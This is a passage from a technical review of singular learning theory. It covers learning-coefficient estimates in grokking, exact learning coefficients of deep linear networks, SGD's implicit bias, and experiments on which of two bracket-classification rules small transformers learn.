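That comparison still leaves out part of each network. The memorising formula includes only the output weights, but 1,024 frozen features cannot in general fit 1,124 examples exactly, so the hidden weights must also change for the loss to reach zero. If both layers are trainable, small weight changes at a typical memorising solution can shift each training output independently of the others. This gives λ ≈ 29,786, the limit in the last row of the table.

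The formula for K_eff neurons assumes that the unused neurons add nothing to λ. But a neuron with all its weights at zero adds a term to the loss that behaves like |v|²|w|⁴, and this term on its own has λ ≈ 26. Nearly a thousand such neurons could add about 26,000 in total, although the true total may be much smaller because their effects may overlap. Which of the two solutions has the lower λ therefore depends on how the unused neurons combine, and none of the formulas determines this.

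The measured scaling doesn't settle the question either. Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ grows linearly with both p and K, as the generic formula predicts. But the memorising value, pK/2, is also linear in both, and so is the number of weights, 3pK. Cullen and colleagues also argue that, because λ̂ grows with K, a wide trained network is not a small solution plus spare neurons. If so, K_eff grows with the width, and the generalising solution is less likely to have the lower λ.

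### Measurements on networks that can only memorise

Experiments from 2023 give better evidence for the expected order because they measured λ̂ on networks trained on a task with no rule to learn. They used a network with a learned embedding and a smooth activation, and compared modular addition with a random commutative operation, where a ∘ b equals b ∘ a but the answers otherwise follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them.

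In networks that had learned addition, λ̂ was close to 8p. In memorising networks, it grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 it matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, these trends give about 200 for the networks that had learned addition and 500 for the memorising ones. The lower estimate for networks that had learned addition agrees with the theory and, unlike Cullen and colleagues' calculation, doesn't depend on an assumption about which neurons are active.

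The two kinds of network were trained to fit different targets, so they are not two minima of the same loss. The quadratic growth became less clear above p = 25, where the networks had trouble fitting the random table. Simple theory for one circuit predicts 4p for addition, half of what the experiments found.

The same experiments gave a different result for width than Cullen and colleagues found. Larger networks had only slightly higher λ̂, and at p = 53, networks that had learned between four and seven separate copies of the rule (each at a different frequency) had estimates within about 10% of each other. This is expected if extra neurons and extra copies add little to the learning coefficient. Architecture, loss and sampler settings all differed between the two sets of experiments, so it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement.

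The 2023 work also tracked λ̂ during training and found that it followed the loss on unseen pairs, even though the estimate used only training pairs. Because a network partway through training is not at a minimum, the experimenters restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient. A later experiment with a different implementation also found that λ̂ tracked the test loss. Another researcher repeated that experiment and also plotted the norm of the weight vector, which followed almost the same curve.

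### What the estimate responds to

Cullen and colleagues ran their sampler with nβ = 30 and a tether strength of γ = 5. Their temperature was much higher than under Lau and colleagues' choice of β = 1/log n, which would give nβ ≈ 160 for 1,124 examples. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 27,136 would require the sampled loss to average about 900 above the trained loss, but a network that outputs the average answer to every question has a loss of only about 0.5.

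The estimates are therefore on a different scale from the formulas, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. When they changed only the tether and the sampler's step size, the estimate for one trained network varied by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and interpreted only relative changes.

Fixed settings make runs comparable, but the estimate can still change for reasons other than λ. Suppose the loss in one direction is (h/2)w², with curvature h. The true λ is 1/2 for any positive h. With the tether, the sampler's position has variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the estimate at equilibrium is

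λ̂ = ½ × h/(h + γ/(nβ)) = ½ × h/(h + 1/6)

| Curvature h | True λ | λ̂ with nβ = 30, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

If training makes a direction flatter without making it completely flat, λ̂ falls even though λ does not. When all the curvatures are far below 1/6, λ̂ is about three times the Hessian trace, which may be why the two curves stayed so close during the transition. It would also explain part of the sensitivity to γ, since λ̂ is proportional to 1/γ in flat directions.

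The chains were also short. With a step size of 0.0001, a flat direction takes thousands of steps to reach equilibrium under the tether, but Cullen and colleagues ran each chain for 700 steps and discarded 100 of them. Flat directions therefore contribute even less than the table suggests.

After generalisation, λ̂ fell while the trace rose, which is better evidence for a fall in λ than the peak and decline during grokking, when λ̂ and the trace moved together. One would see this separation if the loss came to depend on fewer directions, more sharply in each. By the same formula, a sharp direction adds at most 1/2 to λ̂ but can add any amount to the trace. For example, 1,000 directions with curvature 0.1 have a trace of 100 and a λ̂ of about 188. If training replaced them with 100 directions with curvature 2, the trace would double to 200, λ̂ would drop to about 46, and the true λ would fall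 from 500 to 50.

### Does the drop in free energy predict the waiting time?

If λ drives the transition, the difference in free energy between the solutions might affect how long a run takes to grok. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this idea with a law borrowed from chemistry. The Arrhenius law relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier it must cross. Lakkapragada's version is

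waiting time ∝ exp(β_eff ΔF)

where ΔF is the free energy of the memorising network minus that of the generalising one, and β_eff depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for p = 53 and recorded each at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. Of these, 168 (33.6%) grokked. Among the networks that grokked, a linear fit of the log waiting time against ΔF had a negative slope and a low R², so ΔF accounted for little of the variation. Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis.

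The sign is a problem for that reading. If β_eff is positive, as an inverse temperature should be, the formula predicts a positive slope. The paper also states that ΔF is negative, but by its own definition ΔF is positive when free energy falls. So it is unclear whether larger drops in free energy went with longer or shorter waits.

Leaving out the 332 networks that had not grokked by the end of their runs could also distort the slope. Any networks that needed more time are among them, so the longest waiting times are missing. If those networks also had unusual free energies, including them would change the fitted line.

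The hypothesis also uses ΔF, the difference between the two sides of the barrier, in place of the barrier's height. Wang and Zhu's formula for Langevin dynamics contains the barrier height and the λ of the region the process is leaving, but not the λ of the destination. So even if a process followed that formula exactly, a weak correlation with ΔF would not be surprising. Lakkapragada names estimating barriers as the next step.

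A second test used 60 very small networks that learn to pack several features into a few dimensions and pass through a series of abrupt changes. The slope was positive, but a simpler method of detecting the changes made it negative, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. In a footnote, Lakkapragada also mentions an exception to the usual ranking. On a task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network meant to memorise had a lower λ̂ than a linear model built from the right frequencies. The two models have different parameters, so they are not competing minima of one network, but the case illustrates that a memorising solution need not have the higher λ.

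### Simpler structure after generalisation

There is plenty of evidence that networks become simpler in some sense when they grok. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on four modular operations with p = 97 and examined it at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. They copied the activity of single attention heads from one question to a second and measured how far the output moved toward the first question's answer.

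At 1,000 steps, while the network was memorising, influential heads were scattered across all the layers. By 100,000 steps they were concentrated in the early and late layers, and bypassing the heads in layers 16 to 31 hardly changed the accuracy. The internal representations of the 97 numbers had also formed a ring, which suits arithmetic that wraps around. Complexity, measured by how compressible the weights are after each is rounded to one of four levels, dropped sharply over the same period.

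*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* similarly finds that complexity rises as networks memorise and falls as they generalise. These results make a fall in λ more plausible, because when a network stops using some layers and neurons, more of its weights can often change without affecting the loss. But neither compressibility nor the number of influential heads determines λ, which measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance is reduced.

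Zhang and colleagues link their findings to λ through a separate model, the Singular Feature Machine. It stores a p × p grid of coefficients, one for each pair of frequencies, and they use half the number of non-zero coefficients as a stand-in for λ. A grid that memorises has about p² non-zero coefficients, while one that performs addition needs only the p coefficients on the diagonal. For p = 97, the stand-in therefore falls from 4,704.5 to 48.5.

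The machine makes this change because its objective includes a penalty of β log n for every non-zero coefficient, and its update rule deletes coefficients below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues built this preference for fewer coefficients into the machine. They say that they did not derive it from SGD and that it does not prove anything about the transformer. They also let n stand for an effective sample size that grows with training time, although the number of examples in a grokking run is fixed. The machine shows what a free-energy transition would look like on this task, but not whether SGD undergoes one.

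### Other reasons for λ̂ to fall

A network can reach perfect training accuracy while its squared error is still above zero, and even a small loss can have a nonzero gradient. For a Bayesian learner with 1,124 examples, a gap of 100 in the learning coefficient λ affects the posterior as much as a loss difference of 0.62 per example, which is more than the loss of a network that always outputs the average answer. So if the true gap is that large, the loss remaining after memorisation would hardly affect the posterior.

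SGD follows the gradient of whatever loss remains and doesn't trade loss off against λ in this way. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, even a very slight slope can move the weights far. If the slope leads toward a generalising solution, λ̂ will fall on the way. The transition also doesn't require the noise-driven drift toward lower λ that Larsson described, since Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked without SGD noise.

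Weight decay offers another explanation, as in the circuit-efficiency account. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that, plotted against the weight norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore have low training loss and still generalise badly until its norm shrinks. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) also reports that several forms of regularisation speed up grokking. Since the weight norm and λ̂ traced almost the same curve in the repeated experiment, a fall in λ̂ on this task could be a by-product of shrinking weights. In a transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its input, however, λ̂ fell during later stages of training while the weight norm rose.

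The possible effect of weight decay in Cullen and colleagues' runs depends on the optimizer, which they do not name, although they discuss their results in terms of SGD. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵ shrink each weight by one part in a billion per step, or 0.09% over the 900,000 steps in 100,000 epochs of nine batches. Decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, would be just as weak. Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty, however, rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. Once the loss gradient is small, the penalty can move a weight by up to about 0.0001 per step, so weight decay could control the late part of the run. A run with Adam would not be a test of plain SGD.

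Changing the learning rate can also change which solution training reaches, even when the data, and so the λ of every available solution, stay the same. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), training with Adam on 20% of the table for p = 127 led to generalising solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but to a non-generalising one at 0.005.

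During the transition itself, we cannot separate the effect of λ from that of curvature using Cullen and colleagues' curves, and they do not report the weight norm, which would help to separate the effect of λ from that of weight decay. After generalisation, the Hessian trace rises while λ̂ keeps falling, so a steady drift toward lower curvature cannot fully explain the fall. If the optimizer was plain SGD, weight decay was too weak to explain it either, which would leave the remaining slope of the loss or a real pull toward lower λ. If the optimizer was Adam with an L2 penalty, weight decay could have simplified the network, as Cullen and colleagues suggest, and that would be enough to explain the fall.

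## Deep linear networks: which of the exactly known minima does SGD reach?

Nobody can yet compute λ exactly for the solutions that trained networks reach in modular arithmetic, but it can be computed exactly for deep linear networks. A deep linear network has layers W₁ to W_L with no nonlinearity between them, so it computes y = Mx, where M = W_L … W₂W₁. Many weight settings give the same M and therefore exactly equal loss on any dataset, but their learning coefficients can differ.

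The choice between training loss and population loss also matters less for deep linear networks, because both give the same λ at every solution if the targets have no noise and the training inputs span the input space.

### Exact values of λ

Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, studied the two-layer case. In 2024, Aoyagi found λ for any number of layers. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers the slightly different case of layers with biases. The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks, for which *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds.

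Aoyagi's formula is complicated, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, showed that it has a simple geometric meaning. The weights that multiply to M form a set made of several pieces, which can have different dimensions. The lowest λ anywhere on this set is

λ = (number of parameters − dimension of the largest piece) / 2

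For most loss functions, the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the lowest λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore call deep linear networks "mildly singular". They expect a similar rule to hold at each minimum but have not proved it.

For two square layers of width h and a target of rank r, their result reduces to

λ = (h² − ⌊(h − r)²/4⌋) / 2

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With h = 12 and r = 3, the lowest λ is 62. Four layers of the same width bring it down to 57. The loss is a sum of 144 squares, one for each entry of the product, so λ can never exceed 72. Two-layer minima with an invertible layer have exactly this value, because the other layer must then match the target in all 144 entries.

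Furman and Lau estimated λ at the endpoints of SGD runs, and the estimates matched Aoyagi's formula for the lowest value. Their estimates at randomly chosen minima matched the formula too, so the match at the SGD endpoints is weak evidence that SGD finds the most degenerate minima. Their networks also ranged over several orders of magnitude in size, and a difference like the one between 62 and 72 is hard to see on that scale.

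### A network with two 2 × 2 layers

The smallest useful example has two 2 × 2 layers, A followed by B, and a target of zero. With independent inputs of unit variance, the loss is ½‖BA‖², half the sum of the squared entries of BA. Its minima are all pairs (A, B) with BA = 0, a set in an eight-dimensional parameter space. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list three pieces of this set.

| Minima | Dimension of the piece | λ |
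|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B invertible | 4 | 2 |
| B = 0, A invertible | 4 | 2 |
| BA = 0, neither layer invertible | 5 | 3/2 |

Suppose A = 0 and B is invertible. Changing any of the four entries of A then raises the loss, but changing B alone does not. The loss behaves like a sum of four squares, so λ = 2.

Now suppose both layers have rank 1. For example, A could have a one in its top-left corner and B a one in its bottom-right corner, with zeros elsewhere. Small changes to the weights can shift three of the four entries of BA independently. When those three are zero, both layers still have rank 1, which forces the fourth entry to be zero too. The loss therefore behaves like a sum of three squares, so λ = 3/2.

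The pieces meet where A = 0 and B is not invertible, so no loss barrier separates them. At n = 10,000, the gap of 0.5 in learning coefficient gives the rank-1 minima posterior odds of 100 to 1, up to a constant factor.

### How the starting weights decide

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA. The layers then follow

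dA/dt = −BᵀG and dB/dt = −GAᵀ

Multiplying out shows that BᵀB and AAᵀ both change at the rate −(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB). Their difference,

C = BᵀB − AAᵀ,

therefore stays constant throughout training. Gradient flow always reaches zero loss on this task, since the gradient vanishes only where BA = 0. The eigenvalues of C at the start then determine which kind of minimum it reaches:

- If both eigenvalues are positive, BᵀB = C + AAᵀ is positive definite. B is invertible at the end, so A must be zero, and λ = 2.
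- If both are negative, the same argument with the layers exchanged gives B = 0 and λ = 2.
- If one is positive and one is negative, neither layer can be invertible at the end. An invertible B would force A = 0 and make C positive definite, and an invertible A would make it negative definite. Both layers have rank 1, and λ = 3/2.

The table follows two runs with diagonal layers, listing the diagonal entries of each matrix.

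| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B at the start | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| A at the start | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 |
| BA at the start | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| C | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, −0.75 |
| B at the end | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.87, 0 |
| A at the end | 0, 0 | 0, 0.87 |
| Squared weight norm at the end | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hessian trace at the end | 3 | 3 |
| λ at the end | 2 | 3/2 |

The runs start with the same function, loss and weight norm, and end with the same function, loss, norm and Hessian trace but different λ. The earlier comparison of λ with norm and curvature required a pair like this. In this pair, gradient flow shows no bias toward the lower λ.

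One can also calculate how often random starting weights lead to each outcome. If all the weights are drawn from the same zero-mean Gaussian, C has eigenvalues of opposite sign with probability π/4. This probability changes if the layers start at different scales.

| Typical size of B's weights relative to A's | Runs ending at λ = 3/2 | Runs ending at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 21% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
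| 10 | 16% | 84% |

With equal scales, most runs end at the minimum with the lower λ, but only because of how the starting weights are distributed. More training examples would not change the share of runs that reach each minimum, whereas the posterior odds in favor of the lower λ grow as the square root of n, the number of examples.

The argument extends to wider layers. For two h × h layers and a zero target, if C has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, gradient flow ends where B has rank p and A has rank q, with

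λ = (h² − pq) / 2

At h = 10, λ ranges from 37.5 when p = q = 5 to 50 when all the eigenvalues have the same sign. Random layers of equal scale usually give about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so most runs end at or near the lowest λ even without noise.

A wide hidden layer can give every minimum the same λ, so SGD has no minimum with a lower λ to prefer. For a network with two inputs, two outputs and three or four hidden units, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi find that the largest piece of the solution set for a zero target has four dimensions fewer than the parameter space. The lowest λ is then 2. Since the loss is a sum of four squares, λ cannot be higher than 2 either, so it is 2 at every minimum.

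### Finite steps and noise

Real training takes finite steps on random batches. If G is now the gradient on one batch, a step with learning rate η changes the conserved matrix to

C_new = C + η²(AGᵀGAᵀ − BᵀGGᵀB)

The loss on every batch depends on the weights only through BA, so the terms proportional to η cancel for any batch, and batch noise has no first-order effect on C. In both runs in the table, full-gradient steps with η = 0.01 would change each eigenvalue by about 0.001 over all of training. With Gaussian inputs and one example per batch, the change would be about four times as large, still far too small to turn 0.75 negative.

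Isotropic noise would remove this dependence on the starting weights. Suppose a run has reached A = 0 with B invertible, and let s be the smaller singular value of B, which measures how far B is from being singular. Isotropic noise pulls s toward zero with drift −2/s, as on the x₁-axis in Larsson's example, so B becomes singular in a finite time and the run then moves into the piece with λ = 3/2. By contrast, SGD without label noise stops once BA = 0.

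Label noise keeps SGD moving, and its second-order effect on C accumulates over long runs. If the noise has variance σ² in each output and each batch contains b examples, each step near a minimum multiplies C by 1 − 2η²σ²/b on average. At η = 0.01, σ = 1 and b = 1, C shrinks by a factor of e about every 5,000 steps.

The average shrinkage leaves the signs of the eigenvalues unchanged, but once C is small, random fluctuations can flip them. By then both layers are close to zero, and the minimum where both equal zero has λ = 3/2. Label noise can therefore move a run from the higher λ toward the lower one, through the drift toward a lower Hessian trace that Li and colleagues described. On this task, the trace equals twice the squared weight norm, so the run moves toward the smallest weights, which happen to have the lower λ.

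### Noise while the network is learning

Corlouer and colleagues examine how noise affects the path to a solution when the target is not zero. They approximate SGD by a continuous random process whose noise has the same covariance as SGD's. They assume independent Gaussian inputs with unit variance and a fresh batch at each step. They also assume that the network stays aligned with the target's singular vectors and that each pair of neighbouring layers stays balanced, which for two layers means C = 0.

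Under these assumptions, the network learns each singular value s of the target separately. If w is the network's current value for that component, or mode, then the gradient alone changes it at the rate

dw/dt = L w^(2 − 2/L) (s − w)

where L is the number of layers. Learning is slow while w is small, then speeds up, and larger singular values come first. With two layers and a starting value of 0.001, a mode with s = 1 is half learned at time 3.5, one with s = 0.7 at 4.7, and one with s = 0.4 at 7.5.

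Noise adds random motion to each mode and slightly changes its average rate. In a six-layer network with five singular values to learn, SGD learned them in the same order as gradient descent but took longer. The continuous approximation does not capture all of this delay. In one comparison, simulating it took 30 units of time to learn every mode, while SGD took 200.

Corlouer and colleagues also derived where each mode settles. Without label noise, its distribution collapses to the single value s, as in gradient flow. With label noise of variance σ², it is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with the loss. For a small learning rate, this is close to a Gaussian centred slightly above s, with variance

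η L σ² s^(2 − 2/L) / (2b)

They suspect that this describes only finite training times, and that in the long run the distribution collapses to a point here too.

Most of the experiments used 12 × 12 layers and a target with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The learning rate was 0.005, each batch held one example, and the starting weights had a variance of 12⁻³, or about 0.0006. Label noise of variance 0.1 spread the largest mode into a roughly Gaussian distribution. For a two-layer network with these settings, the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 0.02.

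These results describe the matrix the network computes, which is the same at all the minima. A Boltzmann distribution for each singular value therefore does not show that SGD samples the weights as a Bayesian learner would. In the two-layer version of this task, minima with equal loss have learning coefficients from 62 to 72, but Corlouer and colleagues did not estimate the coefficient at the endpoints of training.

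Assuming balanced weights also fixes the final λ in advance. If C = 0 at the end of training, both layers must have the same rank as the target, here 3. Any other solution can be moved arbitrarily close to a solution of this kind without changing the product of the layers, and λ at the limit is no higher than at the original solution. An exactly balanced network that learns the target therefore ends at the lowest λ, 62, with or without noise.

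Small random initial weights come close to this case. At the start of these experiments, the eigenvalues of C are at most about 0.03 in absolute value, while the weights for the largest mode grow to about 1. The nine directions in which the target is zero then behave roughly like a separate 9 × 9 network. If C has four eigenvalues of one sign and five of the other in those directions, λ is again 62.

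Corlouer and colleagues also tested how well SGD preserves C. Layers that started balanced stayed approximately balanced. When training started from ordinary random weights, the imbalance changed little in absolute terms but became smaller relative to the growing weights. Both results agree with the calculation that finite steps change C only at second order.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

*Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) gives the most direct evidence that SGD noise can determine which of several separate minima training reaches. The paper studies matrix completion, in which a network is trained on some entries of a matrix to predict the rest. The loss includes a penalty of ρ times the squared weight norm (weight decay). With three or more layers, this loss has separate local minima that correspond to matrices of different ranks.

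Wang and Jacot proved that for small enough ρ and learning rate, SGD can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but can never jump back. A jump to lower rank can happen when SGD, by chance, draws examples from only one column of the matrix for a long time, because weight decay then shrinks the weights used only for the other columns. If each of L layers has a small weight u in some direction, the data gradient on each layer is proportional to u^(L−1), while the weight decay term is proportional to u. With three or more layers, weight decay is stronger once u is small enough, so the weights in that direction can't grow back.

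Such a run of examples may take extremely long to occur. The proof also relies on SGD drawing examples independently, whereas most training shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch. Wang and Jacot acknowledge both limitations.

In the experiments, the network was trained on three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix: ones on the diagonal and a number ε below it. Setting the missing entry to 1/ε gives a matrix of rank 1. When ε was small, gradient descent almost always produced a much smaller value, which gives rank 2.

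For ε = 0.25, they trained a three-layer network with a hidden width of 100 and ρ = 0.1, raising the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.2 after 500 steps. At various times they copied the network and trained the copy with ρ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02 so that it could fit the data. Copies made before about step 2,000 reached rank 2, and later copies reached rank 1. At ε = 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

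The minima do not have equal loss once the penalty is included. Wang and Jacot show that an L-layer network needs a squared norm of at least L times the sum of s_i^(2/L) to produce a matrix with singular values s_i. For ε = 0.25 and three layers, this minimum is about 7.9 for the rank-1 solution and 5.9 for the best rank-2 solution. At ρ = 0.001, both solutions fit the three known entries almost perfectly, but the rank-2 solution's penalised loss is lower by about 0.002. The jumps happened at ρ = 0.1, where the penalty distorts the fit much more.

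Here too, the lower-rank solution does not have a lower λ. Without the penalty, small weight changes at either solution can shift all three known entries independently, so λ = 3/2 for both. With a small penalty, each solution belongs to a smooth set of equivalent minima related by rotations of the hidden layers. If each of the two hidden layers has 100 units, the network has 10,400 weights. The set has 394 dimensions at rank 2 but 198 at rank 1, where the solution uses fewer directions. λ is half the number of remaining dimensions, which gives 5,003 at rank 2 and 5,101 at rank 1.

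So when SGD jumps to lower rank, λ stays the same for the data loss and rises for the penalised loss. Wang and Jacot point out that Langevin dynamics could jump to higher or lower rank, so their theorem is evidence against treating SGD as a Bayesian sampler on this task.

### Sparser solutions in diagonal networks

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) compares gradient descent and SGD on the model that Li and colleagues used, in which each input x_j has the coefficient u_j² − v_j². There are more inputs than training examples, and there is no label noise or weight decay. Both methods reach the same training loss, zero, but SGD finds a sparser solution, meaning one closer to using only a few inputs.

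The reason is a conserved quantity much like C. Gradient flow keeps each product u_j v_j constant, so if all the weights start at α, each product stays at α². A smaller α is known to give a sparser solution. In SGD with one example per batch, each step multiplies u_j by 1 − ηex_j and v_j by 1 + ηex_j, where e is the current prediction error. Their product therefore changes by a factor of

1 − η²e²x_j²

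The change is again second order in the learning rate, but it always shrinks the product, so the changes accumulate. A full-gradient step averages over the examples before squaring, so it shrinks the product less.

Pesme and colleagues analysed a continuous version of SGD and proved that, with high probability, it reaches the solution that gradient flow would have reached from the smaller starting scale

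α_end = α exp(−2η a_j × the integral of the training loss over time)

where a_j is the average of x_j² over the training examples. Slower convergence makes the integral larger and the solution sparser. Adding label noise during training strengthens the effect for the same reason, though too much of it can stop the weights from converging.

They tested the theorem with 40 examples, 100 inputs and a true solution that used five of the inputs. Starting from α = 0.01, SGD predicted unseen data better than gradient descent. They then calculated α_end from the SGD run and started gradient descent from those values. This time gradient descent reached nearly the same solution as SGD, so the noise had acted like a change in the starting weights.

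Both solutions have a learning coefficient λ of 20. Since α_end is positive, no weight is exactly zero at the end of either run, and the earlier calculation for this model showed that λ is then half the number of training examples.

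## Repeated runs: which of two valid solutions does SGD reach?

Deep linear networks have known learning coefficients but can only compute linear functions. For nonlinear networks, researchers can choose a task with two known solutions, train many copies of a network, and count how many reach each solution. The count tests whether SGD prefers the solution with the lower learning coefficient only if both solutions have the same loss and researchers have estimated the coefficient for each.

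### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. One possible rule, the equal-count rule, accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The stricter proper-nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from the left. The string `(())` passes both rules, `((()` fails both, and `))((` passes only the equal-count rule.

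Li and colleagues left strings like `))((` out of the training data, so both rules fit all 200,000 training strings. They tested the networks on 1,000 of the excluded strings and scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that checks nesting gets 100% and one that only counts parentheses gets 0%.

They trained 270 networks, each with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination, they used five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds it had trained on.

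| Layers | Networks | Scored exactly 0% | Scored at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Depth and weight decay had the largest effects, and the number of heads had no significant effect. Many networks scored in between. Of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, 18 accepted any excluded string that began with an opening bracket, which matches neither rule and scores about 55%. This shortcut would fail on the training data, so Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from a circuit that forms early, and that later training suppresses the circuit only on the kinds of string that appear in that data.

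Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to learn counting, but two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting. At the highest weight decay, all the two-layer networks learned nesting. So neither rule is simpler at every depth, and an explanation based on λ or weight norm must account for why the ranking changes with depth. Weight decay also changes how often runs reach each rule without changing the λ of the training loss, so the Bayesian view can explain the shift only by treating weight decay as a prior or as part of the loss.

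With these settings fixed, the starting weights and the order of the data mattered about equally. Changing either one could move the score by more than 90 percentage points. The starting weights alone therefore do not determine the outcome, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that training runs from a single starting point reached several valleys.

The two rules also appear at different times. Networks could settle on equal counts while still learning to fit the training data, but those that settled on nesting often did so long after fitting it. This late change could be a drift toward lower λ among solutions that fit the data, but Li and colleagues did not estimate λ, and the change could also come from weight decay or from the small remaining loss, as in grokking.

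Li and colleagues' second task was to turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network can correctly move the main verb's "does" to the front, or it can move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Both rules gave the same answer on the training sentences. The team compared 79 six-layer networks that differed essentially only in their starting weights and data order. The precision and recall they report for one predictor imply that about 53 of the 79 mostly followed the correct rule, so random variation alone split the networks about two to one.

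Neither experiment is a clean test of plain SGD. The question networks used Adam, and the bracket networks used code based on minGPT, whose default optimizer is AdamW.

Li and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict a bracket network's rule from only its depth, width and weight decay. The classifier ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one 95% of the time. This fell to 54%, close to guessing, for combinations of depth and weight decay it had not seen. The result fits Levine's remark that researchers can currently observe which extrapolation gradient descent selects but cannot predict it.

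### Do the frequencies match posterior odds?

In *Patterning*, discussed below, 100 networks trained on the original bracket data had a mean score of 0.310. If each network followed one rule completely, 69 would count brackets and 31 would check nesting, so the odds would be about 2.2 to 1 in favor of counting.

With 200,000 different training examples, a gap of 1 in λ gives posterior odds of 200,000 to 1, up to a constant factor. Odds of 2.2 to 1 would need a gap of about 0.07. The gap could be that small, or the constant could offset a larger one, but the formula doesn't normally predict a mix of solutions across runs at this sample size. The rule that SGD reaches more often could still be the one the posterior favours.

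Two networks with equal accuracy can also have different losses. In two-way classification, each wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so a network that is wrong on 1% of its training examples has an average loss of at least 0.0069. The difference between that loss and one close to zero affects the posterior as much as a gap of about 114 in λ. Testing the equal-loss claim would require comparing the two groups' training losses as well as their accuracy.

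### Choosing examples to change λ

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet tried to change the λ of each rule by changing the training data, while keeping every example consistent with both rules. If SGD favours low λ, raising the λ of the nesting rule should produce more networks that learn the counting rule.

To choose the examples, they used a quantity called susceptibility. For an example x and a trained network w*, it is

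χ_x = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ_x(w) − L(w))

where L is the average loss, ℓ_x is the loss on x, and the covariance runs over parameters w sampled near w*. A positive value means that giving x more weight should raise the average loss of the sampled parameters above the loss at w*. This average is also what λ̂ measures, so Wang and Murfet treat a positive susceptibility as a prediction that λ̂ will rise.

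Wang and Murfet want to raise λ̂ for one rule and lower it for the other with the smallest possible change to the data. If the two rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated across examples and equal in overall size, the best change weights each example in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. They therefore looked for examples with large differences. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings and compared the three highest-scoring of 30 trained networks with the three lowest-scoring.

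Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Their susceptibility was higher in the nesting networks.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one type, and closing brackets are ahead in the running count for at least as much of the string as opening brackets are, as in `))()`. Their susceptibility was higher in the counting networks.

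Both rules reject all of these strings. Wang and Murfet generated more of each kind and used them to replace some of the 100,000 false examples in the original data. For the Almost Nested dataset, they removed 36,600 examples and added 18,300 new strings, each included twice. For Almost Equal, they report removing 67,100 examples and adding 19,000 new strings, each included four times, which would make that dataset about 8,900 examples larger than the original.

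They then took 15 three-layer networks trained on the original data and estimated λ̂ for each on all three datasets. Finally, they trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

| Training data | Change in λ̂ from the original data | Mean score of the new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | large rise for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
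| Almost Equal | fall for both rules, much larger for nesting | 0.497 |

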